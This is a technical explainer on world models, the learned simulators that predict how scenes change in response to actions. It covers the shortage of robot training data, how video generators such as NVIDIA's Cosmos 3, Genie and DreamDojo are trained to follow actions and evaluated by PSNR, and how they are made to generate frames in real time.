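# World models for spatial intelligence: generated interactive environments for robots, vehicles and games

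## What a world model is and why robotics wants one

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will look or change, given its past and an action. Engineers train one on video, sensor recordings and logs of what people or machines did. The trained model can stand in for the environment it learned from, because a person, program or robot can try an action in it and get the predicted result. Since 2024, laboratories have turned large video generators into world models, and some of these now generate a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it. People play such scenes as games, developers of self-driving cars simulate traffic in them, and roboticists use them to test and train robots that would otherwise have to practise on real objects, which is slow and breaks things.

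### The loop between an agent and its environment

Martin Hebert, a roboticist and the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, used the example of a robot arm picking up a coffee cup to explain why robotics is harder than predicting the next word of a sentence (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). The arm has to account for the shape of the scene, the motion of its own hand and the contact between hand and cup.

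The *state* of this scene is its full condition at one moment, including where the cup stands, how heavy it is, how much coffee it holds, how slippery the glaze is, and the angle and speed of every joint in the arm. The robot has only *observations*, the data from its sensors, which are usually camera images and never capture the full state. A program called the *policy* uses the observations to choose an *action*, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The action changes the state, the cameras record a new observation, and the policy chooses again.

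Textbooks on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward, have included versions of this loop for decades, as Fei-Fei Li points out in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). Li is a Stanford computer scientist and a co-founder of World Labs, a company that builds world models. The loop is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. It is "partially observable" because the agent receives observations but never the state itself, and "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The loop is closed if each action depends on the latest observation. In an open loop the actions are fixed beforehand, so if someone nudges the cup in the meantime, the gripper misses it.

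A world model takes over the part of the loop in which the environment responds. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, define it as a mapping:

T : S × A → Π(S)

Here S is the set of possible states, A the set of possible actions, and Π(S) the set of probability distributions over states. Given a state and an action, T returns a probability for each possible next state. Suppose the gripper is touching the cup near its rim and the action is a short push. A good T puts most of the probability on states in which the cup has slid a little, some on states in which it has tipped over, and almost none on states in which it has sunk through the table. ABC News quotes a shorter description from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who says a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions."

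Applying T repeatedly, each time starting from the state it last predicted, gives a *rollout*. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, uses "trajectory" for steps that an agent takes in the real environment, where it can break a cup, and "rollout" for steps that a model imagines. Oh also stresses that T contains no goal, so the same T can be used for lifting the cup or pouring from it, whereas an agent that learns purely by trial and reward has to start again with each new task.

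### Why one image is not enough

A robot's world model has no access to the true state, so in practice it has to predict the next observation from earlier ones. It needs more than the latest image. A single image of a cup in the middle of a table could show a cup at rest or one sliding towards the edge, and the next frames would differ. One earlier frame is enough to tell the two cases apart. If the robot's arm hides the cup, only older frames contain evidence that the cup is still there.

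This can be put exactly. Write h for the whole history of images and actions so far, a for the next action and o′ for the next image. Then

p(o′ | h, a) = Σ b(s) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(o′ | s′)

where the sum runs over all present states s and next states s′, and b(s) is the probability, given the history, that the scene is now in state s. The middle factor is the transition function T. The last factor is the camera, which turns a state into a picture. History enters only through b, and a longer history helps by narrowing b down. If the latest image fixed the state completely, older images would add nothing, but images rarely do that. Some things no amount of watching will settle. A closed travel mug looks the same full or empty, so a sensible prediction of how it will swing stays broad until the gripper has lifted it.

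Oh describes how one common family of models carries this out. The network keeps a running memory. At each step it updates the memory from the memory's previous value, the previous action and the previous *latent*, a compressed numerical code for an image. An encoder then compresses the newest image into a latent with the help of the memory, while a dynamics network guesses that latent from the memory alone. A decoder turns latents back into pictures. During a rollout no new images arrive, so the model puts its own guesses where the encoded images would have gone, one after another, and its small errors feed into later steps. Researchers call the resulting build-up *drift*. (Some designs drop the decoder and predict only abstract features of what comes next.)

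### Renderers, simulators and planners

Computer vision, robotics and generative AI each use the term "world model" differently. To address this, Li sorts systems by which part of the loop they output, in the June 2026 essay from World Labs.

A *renderer* outputs observations as pixels for people to view, and it is judged by how good the pictures look. An ordinary text-to-video generator is a renderer. Its drone shot over a city may look flawless, but a car could not drive down the streets in it. A *simulator* outputs state in a form that a program can compute with. A physics engine, the software that works out how bodies move and collide in a game or an engineering package, is a simulator because a program can read the cup's position and speed from it at any step. A *planner* takes an observation and a goal and outputs the next action, so the policy that lifts the cup is a planner.

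Li's division is broader than the formal definition. A text-to-video generator doesn't take actions as input, and a policy doesn't output a next state, so neither is a T in the sense above. Wang and colleagues excluded pure text-to-video generators from their survey of 200 works for this reason, and they focused more on systems that generate future observations than on those that output actions. Li's classes are useful for sorting what people currently call world models, but a system can belong to one of them without predicting the consequences of any action.

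Marble, World Labs' own product, fits two of the classes, renderer and simulator. It turns a text prompt, photograph or video into a 3D place that a user can explore on a screen. It is a renderer because it outputs the place as Gaussian splats, a cloud of small translucent blobs that a computer can draw quickly from any angle. It is also a simulator because it outputs collision meshes, the surfaces a physics engine needs to work out when one thing touches another. In June, World Labs presented Marble as dissolving the boundary between the two classes. A month later, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief co-written by Li, listed it as a renderer.

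The July label seems safer. A mesh records shape, but Li's own definition of state also includes velocities and every physical property. The mesh of a cup doesn't specify its weight or how it will respond to a push, so the physics engine has to supply both. In September, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a model that blurs the line further, because a single network outputs both video frames and depth maps, which it can turn into splats. The classes describe outputs better than products, though the Atlas model's output is still mostly geometry.

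Wang and colleagues reviewed 163 papers that each present an implemented model and found only 6 whose models let a program query the state of objects, or their physical parameters, while the model runs.

Li thinks this is the gap that matters most. She argues that a system with a faithful state can derive both pictures and the consequences of actions from it, while a system that has mastered only pictures, or only actions, cannot do the same. She is not a neutral party, because her company, World Labs, sells software of this kind. AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $8.2 billion in stock, as Lilly reported in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* (2026). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a rival approach, in which robotics laboratories have further trained pretrained video generators to output future frames and robot actions together, with no explicit simulator in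 between. Such a *world action model* (WAM) combines a renderer and a planner in one network. If WAMs come to work reliably on contact-heavy tasks, the case that explicit state is necessary will be much weaker.

### Spatial intelligence, and an old idea

Li calls the goal of this work *spatial intelligence*, which World Labs' *Research & Insights* page describes, in her words from May 2024, as AI that "perceives, reasons about and acts within 3D space". *From Words to Worlds* (Li, 2025) gives everyday examples, such as parking a car by imagining the gap between bumper and kerb, catching a thrown set of keys, and pouring coffee half asleep without looking at the mug. A world model is one candidate mechanism for this ability. For example, a driver who pictures the narrowing gap is doing something like a rollout.

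The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and test actions in it before taking them, for instance to judge whether a bridge design would hold. According to Zhang and colleagues, AI researchers took up the idea in the 1960s, but for decades their systems worked only in narrow settings with explicit rules. Wang and colleagues trace the current line of work to a 2018 system by Ha and Schmidhuber. One network compressed images into latents, a second predicted the next latent, and a small controller learned to act inside the predicted environment. Later work on video generation predicted the future as full images instead. By 2024 Google DeepMind's Genie, trained on unlabelled internet video, could generate controllable 2D game scenes, and OpenAI's text-to-video generator Sora had started a wide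 debate over whether a good enough video generator is already a world simulator.

### The shortage of robot data

Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Developers take a model pretrained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs movements. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the blue cup on the tray") and returns the next motor commands. Pretraining exposes the model to a wide range of words and appearances, so a VLA may well recognize a kind of blue cup that never appeared in its robot recordings. But it depends on those recordings to learn how to close a gripper on the cup.

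Generalisation suffers as a result. Many VLAs train on too narrow a range of settings and may not have fully learned even those, according to *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) lists what changes between a demonstration and a working day: objects shift, clutter accumulates, the light is different, and contact never goes quite the same way twice. Li writes in her June essay that almost all the impressive robot videos of the previous two years came from tightly constrained laboratory set-ups with few objects and short tasks. One trade article, 钟's *具身智能的数据墙* (2026), puts success at a grasping task at 89% in simulation and 12% in real homes, but gives no source for either figure, so they are best read as a sign of what people in the industry believe.

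More and better recordings would help, and the industry does not lack money. Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, 2026), but the founders of the warehouse-robot company covered in the same article complain that data are lacking. Language models could learn from the internet, and the largest now train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Potter, *How to Train Your Robot*, 2026). For robots, somebody usually has to produce each recording by hand.

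China has industrialised the process. By the end of June 2026 it had more than 70 robot training sites in operation and another 46 under construction or planned, according to *超70所“学校”，还教不会端盘子？* (2026), a report in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek). At one site in eastern China, a trainer steers a robot arm to pick up a plate and set it on a tray more than a hundred times a day. The site has gathered 30,000 to 40,000 recordings of that one sorting task, each with video, force readings and joint angles. At a hundred a day, one person would need 300 days to make 30,000. Standards have also risen. A team leader at a Beijing centre told the magazine that a recording used to be valid even if the arm missed an object and tried again, but now a moment's hesitation or a tremble makes the whole recording invalid.

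Even so, the collected data may not match the places where robots will work. Robot makers told Yicai Global (*China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026) that the quality of purchased data is uneven and that collection sites lack the complexity of real factories. Filming people is also expensive. An unnamed industry expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) put the cost of shooting an hour of footage at roughly 100 yuan, and the cost of then processing that hour into usable training data at 500 to 700 yuan. The recordings also do not transfer freely between robots, because the effect of a command depends on the robot's *embodiment*, its particular joints, grippers and cameras.

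Engineers can instead train a robot in a physics engine, where dropping a cup does no damage. But someone has to model the cup, the table and the gripper, estimate weights and friction, and set up the lighting, then do much of it again for the next task. Cables and packaging are harder to model because they bend in ways that simple models do not capture. Zhang and colleagues call building such environments slow, specialist work. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, says the labour lies in capturing the particular properties that decide whether a task succeeds. A policy that did well in simulation does worse on the real robot where the model and the real scene differ, a loss that roboticists call the *sim-to-real gap*.

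That leaves internet video, which is plentiful and shows a wide variety of cups, kitchens and hands, but has no action labels. To learn a transition, a model needs the observation before, the action, and the observation after. A clip of someone lifting a mug supplies both observations, but not the forces in the fingers or the commands that would make a two-fingered gripper do the same. Zhang and colleagues name action-labelled interaction data as the scarcest input for world models, since nobody can scrape it from the web.

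Turning a video generator into a world model is an attempt to combine the two kinds of data. The generator first learns from abundant video how scenes tend to change, then learns from a much smaller set of labelled recordings which changes follow from which commands. If that works, a robot could practise in kitchens that no engineer has modelled. Li expects generated worlds to narrow the sim-to-real gap rapidly. Her June essay also warns of a new kind of failure, in which AI-generated geometry looks correct but has the wrong scale or surfaces that pass through themselves, so the physics computed from it is nonsense.

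## How a video generator learns to respond to actions

Engineers start with an autoencoder, a network that compresses video into latents. Next they train a transformer, the kind of network that also underlies language models, to turn random noise into new latents. They add recordings of actions only after this training. *Cosmos 3* (2026), published in June by the chip maker NVIDIA, documents every stage for one family of models designed for robots and vehicles.

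### Compressing the video

An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder compresses a clip into latents, and the decoder rebuilds the clip from them. Training makes the rebuilt clip closer to the original, so the latents come to hold the details that the decoder can't fill in itself. They can omit the exact grain of a tabletop, because the decoder can generate some grain, but they must keep the position of a cup. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 uses the video autoencoder from Wan2.2, an existing open generator, and leaves it unchanged throughout.

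This autoencoder merges every four frames into one latent frame. Within a latent frame, each block of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a single *token*, the unit on which a transformer works. For video of 1280 by 704 pixels at 24 frames a second, the arithmetic runs as follows:

- 1280 / 32 = 40 tokens across and 704 / 32 = 22 tokens down, which makes 40 × 22 = 880 tokens per latent frame.
- 24 / 4 = 6 latent frames a second, which makes 6 × 880 = 5,280 tokens a second.
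- 60 × 5,280 = 316,800 tokens a minute.

(The format goes by the name 720p, but 720 is not a multiple of 32.)

Each token stands for 12,288 colour values, but a minute of video still comes to about as many tokens as two or three novels. Long videos take a lot of compute because of attention, the operation that updates each token using information from the others. If every token attends to every other, the number of pairs grows with the square of the video's length. Cosmos 3 trains on at most 74,000 tokens at once, or 14 seconds of such video. A minute would need about 4.3 times as many tokens and 18 times as many pairs.

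### Turning noise into latents

The transformer learns by *flow matching*. Let x₀ be the latents of a real clip and ε an array of the same shape filled with random noise. For each training example, the engineers draw a noise level σ between 0 and 1 and mix the two along a straight line:

x_σ = σ · ε + (1 − σ) · x₀

At σ = 0 the mixture is the clean clip, and at σ = 1 it is pure noise. As σ grows, the mixture moves in a constant direction, ε − x₀, which engineers call the velocity. The transformer v_θ receives the mixture, the noise level and a set of conditions c, such as a caption or earlier frames, and has to output that velocity. The loss is the squared error, averaged over clips, noise and noise levels:

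L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(x_σ, σ, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

For a latent number with a clean value of 2 and noise of −1, the mixture at σ = 0.25 is 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 2 = 1.25, and the correct velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. A network that outputs −3 has in effect recovered the clean value, since 1.25 − 0.25 × (−3) = 2.

Generation reverses this process. The program starts from pure noise at σ = 1 and lowers σ in small steps, each time subtracting the step size multiplied by the predicted velocity. A single large step would produce a blur, because pure noise contains no trace of any particular clip, and the output with the smallest expected error is an average over every clip that fits the conditions. Small steps settle the rough layout first and the detail later. Full-quality generation takes dozens of steps, and cutting that to a handful requires another stage of training.

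To train the model to continue a scene, the engineers leave the first latent frames of a clip clean, add noise to the rest, and compute the loss only on the noisy frames. With one clean latent frame, the model learns to animate a still image. Two clean latent frames cover the first five frames of video, so they also show how things were moving.

At this point the model predicts what tends to happen next, and a user can steer it only through the caption. If the first frame shows a gripper beside a cup, the model may show the gripper lifting the cup or pushing it, depending on the starting noise.

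### Two towers and a row of action tokens

Each layer of the Cosmos 3 transformer contains two sets of weights, called towers. The *reasoner* tower processes text and any images the model has to interpret. The *generator* tower processes video latents, sound and actions, which the model produces by removing noise. Both towers start from the weights of a pretrained vision-language model. The Nano version has 16 billion parameters, twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter model it was built from, and the Super version has 64 billion.

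In the attention step, a generator token attends to all the tokens in both towers, whereas a reasoner token attends only to earlier reasoner tokens. The caption therefore shapes the picture, but the partly generated picture doesn't affect how the model encodes the caption. To measure the contribution of its specially trained reasoner, NVIDIA compared it with an ordinary vision-language model in the same role. On PAIBench, a benchmark for generated video, NVIDIA's reasoner raised the score for subjects such as driving and robotics from 73.7 to 75.7 when the model started from text, but only from 80.0 to 80.8 when it started from an image. The smaller gain is the relevant one for a world model, which always starts from an image or earlier frames.

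Actions enter the generator tower as tokens of their own. Cosmos 3 describes most of them as a movement between two moments. If T_t is the position and orientation of a camera or gripper at step t, the action is

ΔT_t = T_{t−1}⁻¹ · T_t

written as three numbers for the shift and six for the rotation. A camera or a car needs only these 9 numbers per step. A single arm needs 10, because the opening of the gripper adds one, and a person's head and two hands need 57. Each embodiment has its own small matrix that converts its numbers into a token of standard width, and all embodiments share the rest of the network. Video and action tokens also carry positions on a common clock, so the network can match a command given half a second into a clip with the latent frame for that moment.

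The placement of the noise then determines what the model does. With clean actions and noisy future frames, it works as a *forward dynamics model*, which predicts the next observations from the actions. With clean video and noisy actions, it is an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the actions from the video. With noise on both, it can act as a robot's policy. On PushT, a small benchmark in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, training all three modes together cut the error of the inferred actions by 72% compared with training each mode alone, but made the predicted frames slightly worse.

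For this stage, NVIDIA assembled 61,300 hours of video with action data. Two thirds of it shows people working with their hands, filmed from head-mounted cameras, and 16% comes from cars. Less than 9% comes from robots, including failed attempts, which teach the model that a gripper can close without grasping anything. Before this stage, the Nano version had trained on 31 trillion tokens of images, video and sound. This stage added 2.4 trillion, and actions made up a quarter of the data mixture, so they account for roughly 2% of the generator's training.

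### Key presses, camera moves, gripper commands and words

Separate tokens are one of several ways to feed a control signal into the network. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni et al., 2026) surveys the alternatives.

One way to make a video generator respond to actions is to add a code for the action to the code for the noise level, which every layer already uses. A small network converts the combined code into a scale γ and a shift β, and the layer replaces its values h with γ · h + β, so the action affects every layer with little extra computation. A second approach is *cross-attention*, in which video tokens gather information from a separate list, such as the encoded words of a sentence. In a third approach, a program uses stored images or 3D points to render a rough view from the requested camera position, and the generator completes the picture.

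| Signal | What it contains | Common ways into the network |
|---|---|---|
| Key press | One choice from a short list, such as "forward" or "jump" | A learned code for each key, through cross-attention or scale and shift |
| Mouse movement | A continuous change of viewing angle | Joined to the video latents |
| Camera pose | Position and rotation | Action tokens, scale and shift, or a rough rendering of the requested view |
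| Robot command | Movement of the joints or gripper, and how far the gripper opens | Action tokens, scale and shift, or attention to the arm's pose |
| Live text | A sentence, such as "make it rain" | A pretrained text encoder, then cross-attention |

The signals also differ in how much of the picture they change. Liu and colleagues note that a camera command moves the viewpoint and leaves the content of the scene mostly unchanged. A sentence can change the weather or the lighting, or add a new character, but it is a poor way to specify a movement of two centimetres. A robot command is precise and continuous, and its effect depends on contact. A difference of a few millimetres between two commands can decide whether a cup moves.

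For robot commands, the moment at which each one reaches the network makes a large difference. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, tested this by training a general video model on recordings from a humanoid robot and changing one design choice at a time. They scored the results with PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which compares a predicted frame with the recorded one pixel by pixel:

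PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

Here MSE is the mean squared error, with pixel values from 0 to 1. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB). Higher is better, and a gain of 3 dB halves the squared error.

In the basic design, every latent frame received the whole sequence of commands, including those for later moments. The researchers first rewrote the commands as changes from the pose at the start of each latent frame, which added 0.3 dB on held-out recordings. Then they gave each latent frame only its own four commands, one for each video frame it covers, which added another 1.1 dB. On unusual movements, such as patting a toy or reaching for an object and missing, the second change added 1.3 dB and the first added almost nothing.

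*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives similar evidence from a robot world model with a different design, in which the video tokens of each frame attend to the arm's pose at that moment. Removing this link lowered PSNR over ten-second rollouts from 23.56 to 21.20 dB for the fixed camera and from 19.18 to 15.69 dB for the camera on the robot's wrist. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so any mistake about the arm's position shifts the whole image.

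### Getting actions out of unlabelled video

All of this requires recorded actions, which most video lacks. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could learn a set of controls without them. Google DeepMind trained Genie 1 on 30,000 hours of internet footage of 2D platform games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed.

Genie 1 has a tokenizer, a latent action model and a dynamics model. The tokenizer is an autoencoder that encodes each patch of a frame as the nearest of 1,024 learned entries in a fixed list, or codebook.

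The latent action model learns to encode what distinguishes one possible next frame from another. Its encoder receives the frames so far plus the next frame, and outputs a code. Its decoder rebuilds the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. The researchers allowed only eight codes, or three bits of information, which is far too little to describe a picture. The code can therefore help the decoder only by marking the most useful distinction, which in a platform game is mostly what the player did. After training, the researchers discarded everything in this component except the eight codes. A player chooses a number from 0 to 7 and learns what it does by trying it, as with the buttons on an unfamiliar controller. Each number kept the same meaning from scene to scene.

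The dynamics model generates the game by predicting the tokens of the next frame from the tokens of past frames and the chosen codes. In training, the researchers hid at least half of the frame tokens at random and had the model fill them in. During play, the model fills in each frame over 25 rounds. Genie 1 produced about one frame a second and could draw on only 16 frames of history, so it was more a demonstration of control than a playable game.

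Bruce and colleagues measured how much the latent action codes control the generated video. They generated a clip with the codes inferred from a real video, generated it again with random codes, and subtracted the second PSNR from the first. If the codes had no effect, the difference would be zero. At the fourth frame, it was 1.91 dB in a mid-sized version of the model. It fell to 1.33 dB when the latent action model used compressed tokens instead of raw pixels, probably because compression had removed some information about movement.

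They also tested whether the codes correspond to real actions. They used the codes to label videos of expert play from a game that the model had almost certainly never seen, then trained a policy to predict those codes. They needed as few as 200 expert samples with the true button presses to translate the codes into buttons, and the policy then did as well as one trained on the true actions from the start. The translation did not use the current image, so each code must have meant much the same thing throughout the game.

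Inverse dynamics labelling is the main alternative. Its developers collect a modest set of videos with recorded actions and train a model to estimate

p(a_t | o_t, o_{t+1})

which is the probability of each action given the observations before and after it. They then run this model over unlabelled video and treat its output as if someone had recorded it. Bruce and colleagues cite VPT, a 2022 project that labelled videos at internet scale in this way and trained a policy on the result. The task is easier than prediction, because the model receives both frames and only has to explain the change between them. Cosmos 3 can do it for driving. On six-second clips from NVIDIA's own cars, after further training on driving data, it recovered the vehicle's path with an average error of about 1 metre, compared with more than 9 metres for the better of two general-purpose 3D vision models.

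Cosmos 3 also used a form of this labelling on its training data, running camera-tracking software over ordinary clips to obtain 4,600 hours of camera movements. That works because a camera's motion affects the whole image, but hands are harder to track. According to Gao and colleagues, software that extracts hand poses often fails when something hides the hand or the camera moves, and it does not cover the arms or the rest of the body.

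Their model, DreamDojo, therefore returns to latent actions, now for human hands. Its training data are 44,711 hours of first-person video of people at work in homes, shops, factories and schools, nearly all of it gathered by crowdsourcing. Eight codes would be too coarse for a hand, so each latent action is a list of 32 continuous numbers. The encoder q infers the action â from two consecutive frames, f_t and f_{t+1}, and the decoder p rebuilds the second frame from the first frame and â. Training maximises

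E[ log p(f_{t+1} | â, f_t) ] − β · KL( q(â | f_t, f_{t+1}) ‖ p(â) )

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second measures how much the encoder's output differs from a fixed reference distribution, which limits how much information the 32 numbers can carry. The weight β is 10⁻⁶.

The researchers then trained the world model on the human videos, using these latent actions as its control signal. A robot's joint commands have a different format, so to adapt the model to a particular robot, they replaced the first layer of the network that reads actions. They then trained the whole model further on a small set of that robot's recordings.

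One test of human video used a humanoid robot handling objects that its own recordings did not include. On the harder of two test sets, PSNR was 19.95 dB without human video, 19.92 dB with human video but no actions, 20.34 dB with latent actions, and 20.47 dB with hand poses measured by a headset. Human video without actions did not help here, and latent actions gave three quarters of the benefit of measured poses. But the benefit was small, since even the measured poses cut the squared error by only about 11%.

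Adding far more video improved the predictions only slightly. On the set of unusual movements, 55 hours of laboratory video raised PSNR from 20.47 to 20.76 dB, and the other 44,656 hours raised it to 20.85 dB. The researchers gave each mixture the same number of training steps, so much of the larger one may have gone unused. The difference was clearer in human ratings. Twelve volunteers judged how well the models followed actions in side-by-side comparisons with a model trained without human video. They preferred the smaller DreamDojo model in 63% of cases and the larger one in 73%.

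In *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained their model, A2World, on about 2.1 million robot trajectories with real action labels instead of latent actions, which they regard as indirect substitutes. Their concern is reasonable. A latent action encodes whatever best explains the next frame, which may include a passer-by or a swinging door as well as the hand. It also misses the forces in the fingers, which video does not record. Real labels avoid the first problem and can avoid the second if they include force, but they limit the data to what people have recorded on robots. Cosmos 3 takes a middle course by using human videos with tracked head and hand positions, but adding these videos to the training data for one two-armed robot improved the predicted frames by only 0.13 dB.

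### How closely the picture follows the command

In June 2026, NVIDIA reported a comparison of its Cosmos 3 models with Ctrl-World on DROID, a public collection of recordings of one type of robot arm in 564 scenes. Each model received one image and 16 gripper commands and had to predict the next 16 frames, which cover about a second. Cosmos 3 Super reached a PSNR of 26.04 dB and Cosmos 3 Nano reached 25.52 dB, against 22.99 dB for Ctrl-World, so the squared error of Super was about half that of Ctrl-World.

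Nearly all of Cosmos 3's lead comes from the training stage that added action data from people, cars and robots, not from the model's size. NVIDIA also fine-tuned versions of Cosmos 3 that had not yet trained on actions, using DROID in the same way. They scored 22.69 dB (Super) and 23.24 dB (Nano), about the same as Ctrl-World, which is based on a 1.5-billion-parameter video model. This is good evidence that skill at following actions carries over from one embodiment to another, although NVIDIA ran the comparison itself.

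PSNR can be used to rank models only within a single test, because resolution, camera position and the choice of clips all affect it. Ctrl-World, for example, scored 23.56 dB over ten-second rollouts in its developers' own test, higher than it scored over one second in NVIDIA's.

PSNR can also hide errors in the part of the picture that a roboticist cares about. Suppose a model gets every pixel right except in a patch covering 1% of the image, where it is wrong by half the full brightness range. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, and the PSNR is 26.0 dB, the same as the best Cosmos 3 score. If that patch contains the cup, a model that leaves the cup behind when the gripper lifts can get the same score as one that slightly blurs the whole table. NVIDIA acknowledges that a plausible rollout need not match the recording pixel for pixel, but defends PSNR as a useful proxy over short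 horizons.

Results for other kinds of control are mixed. To test camera moves, NVIDIA's engineers generated 100 five-second clips, estimated the virtual camera's path in each, and compared it with the path they had requested. The average error was 0.99 metres for the Super version, and 1.39 and 2.88 metres for two rival models. For human hands filmed from a head-mounted camera, the best PSNR was only 16.19 dB, a typical error of about 15% of the brightness range. Part of that error arises because the head moves, bringing things into view that the first image did not show.

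Gao and colleagues report that DreamDojo still handles rare movements, such as slapping and fast waving, badly. They trace the wider problem to robot datasets, which consist mostly of expert demonstrations. In such data, a gripper that reaches for a cup nearly always grasps it, so a model can score well by predicting a successful grasp whatever the commands are.

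## Producing each frame in real time

Video at 24 frames a second, the rate of Google DeepMind's Genie 3, leaves 1,000 / 24 = 41.7 milliseconds (ms) for each frame. If an autoencoder merges four video frames into one latent frame, the program has 4 × 41.7 = 167 ms for each latent frame. In that time it has to read the user's latest action, turn noise into a new latent frame and decode that frame into pixels. If it regularly takes longer, the picture stalls.

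Keeping to this budget makes the video smooth, but the scene can still be slow to respond. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, gives the example of a model that produces 30 frames in a single batch every second. The video runs at 30 frames a second, but a user who presses a key waits a second for a response. The delay between an input and the first frame that shows its effect is called *latency*. People begin to notice a delay at roughly 50 to 60 ms, so Chou and colleagues aimed for less than 50 ms.

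### Why a whole-clip generator cannot react

An ordinary video generator starts with noise in every frame of a clip and removes it from all the frames together, in dozens of passes through the transformer. Chou and colleagues timed several such generators on one B200, an NVIDIA data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The smallest version of Wan2.1, an open generator, took 30 seconds per clip, and the slowest model they tested took 26 minutes.

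A faster chip would shorten the wait but would not make the clip interactive. In these models each token attends to later frames as well as earlier ones, and the first frame is not finished until the last one is, so the program would need all of the user's actions before it could show anything.

### Generating the video in chunks

Engineers therefore make the model *causal*. They take a pretrained whole-clip generator, block attention from each frame to later ones, and train it further to produce the video in order. This is autoregressive generation. If zⁱ is the i-th chunk of latent frames and aⁱ the action for it, the model factorises the video as

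p(z¹, …, zᴺ | a¹, …, aᴺ) = ∏ p(zⁱ | z¹, …, zⁱ⁻¹, a¹, …, aⁱ)

Each factor is a small, separate flow-matching problem. The model starts the new chunk from noise, keeps the earlier chunks fixed, and takes in the newest action.

Chunk size limits how low latency can go. At 24 frames a second, a twelve-frame chunk takes half a second to play, and all its frames depend only on actions from before it began. A key pressed just after the chunk starts therefore has no effect for half a second, even if the next chunk takes no time to compute. With four-frame chunks, this delay falls to 167 ms.

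Computing time adds to the delay. In *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity*, Li and Chen (2026) timed Matrix-Game 2.0, an open model of game worlds, on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. It produced a 12-frame chunk in 376 ms, or 32 frames a second, which is fast enough for smooth video. But a user who presses a key just after the model starts a chunk has to wait for that chunk and the next one, about 750 ms.

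Generating video in smaller chunks reduces latency but also lowers the frame rate. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on one H100, an older data-centre GPU. With chunks of three latent frames, the model ran at 17 frames a second with a latency of 0.69 seconds. With chunks of one latent frame, latency fell to 0.45 seconds, but speed fell to 8.9 frames a second, too slow for real-time playback at the model's 16 frames a second. Smaller chunks require more passes through the network for each second of video, and each pass processes too few tokens to use the GPU fully.

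### Storing earlier attention results

In attention, every token produces a *key*, which helps determine how relevant it is to other tokens, and a *value*, the information it passes on. In a causal model, a finished frame's keys and values never depend on later frames, so the program can compute them once and store them in a *KV cache*, as language models do. For each new chunk, the network then processes only the new tokens and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

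The cache cannot grow indefinitely. At 832 by 480 pixels, Wan2.1 uses 1,560 tokens per latent frame, so 21 latent frames, about five seconds of video, fill 32,760 slots in every layer. Real-time systems usually keep a window of about this length and overwrite the oldest frame with each new one. They need some other form of memory if the user is to return to a place that has left the window and find it unchanged.

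On ten-second videos, Huang and colleagues generated 4.6 frames a second when they recomputed the cache each time the window moved, and 16.1 with a rolling cache, which overwrites old entries instead. At first the rolling cache made the video flicker badly. The autoencoder encodes the first frame by itself, so that frame's latent differs from the others, and the model had never trained without it in the window. The researchers stopped the flicker by hiding the first chunk during training whenever the model generated the last one.

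Updating the cache also takes extra compute. The last denoising pass computes its keys and values from a chunk that still contains some noise, so most systems run the whole transformer once more on the finished chunk, only to refresh the cache.

### Cutting dozens of steps to a few

Since a single large step from noise gives a blurred average, distillation to a few steps needs a measure of success other than squared error. The usual choice is *distribution matching distillation*, which asks whether the fast model's clips are as probable as real ones. The fast model is the student, and its weights θ move against this gradient:

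∇L(θ) = −E[ ( s_real(x̂_t, t) − s_fake(x̂_t, t) ) · ∂x̂/∂θ ]

Here x̂ is a clip from the student and x̂_t is the same clip with noise added at level t. Each s is a *score*, the direction of change that would make the noisy clip more probable. The real score comes from the slow pretrained generator, the teacher, which stands in for real video. The fake score comes from a second network that engineers keep training on the student's own output. The difference between the scores moves the student towards clips that are common in real video and away from clips that are common only in its own output. This discourages blurred averages, which are rare in real video.

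Distribution matching works only if the student starts out reasonably good. *Wonder* (2026) prepares the student by training it to imitate the teacher's path from noise to video at four points. *Causal Forcing++* (2026) instead uses consistency distillation. The teacher takes one small step from a noisy chunk to a slightly less noisy one, and the student learns to predict the same clean chunk from both. Repeating this across all noise levels teaches the student to turn pure noise directly into a finished chunk. The resulting model generates one latent frame at a time in one or two steps, with half the first-frame latency of an earlier version that used four steps and larger chunks.

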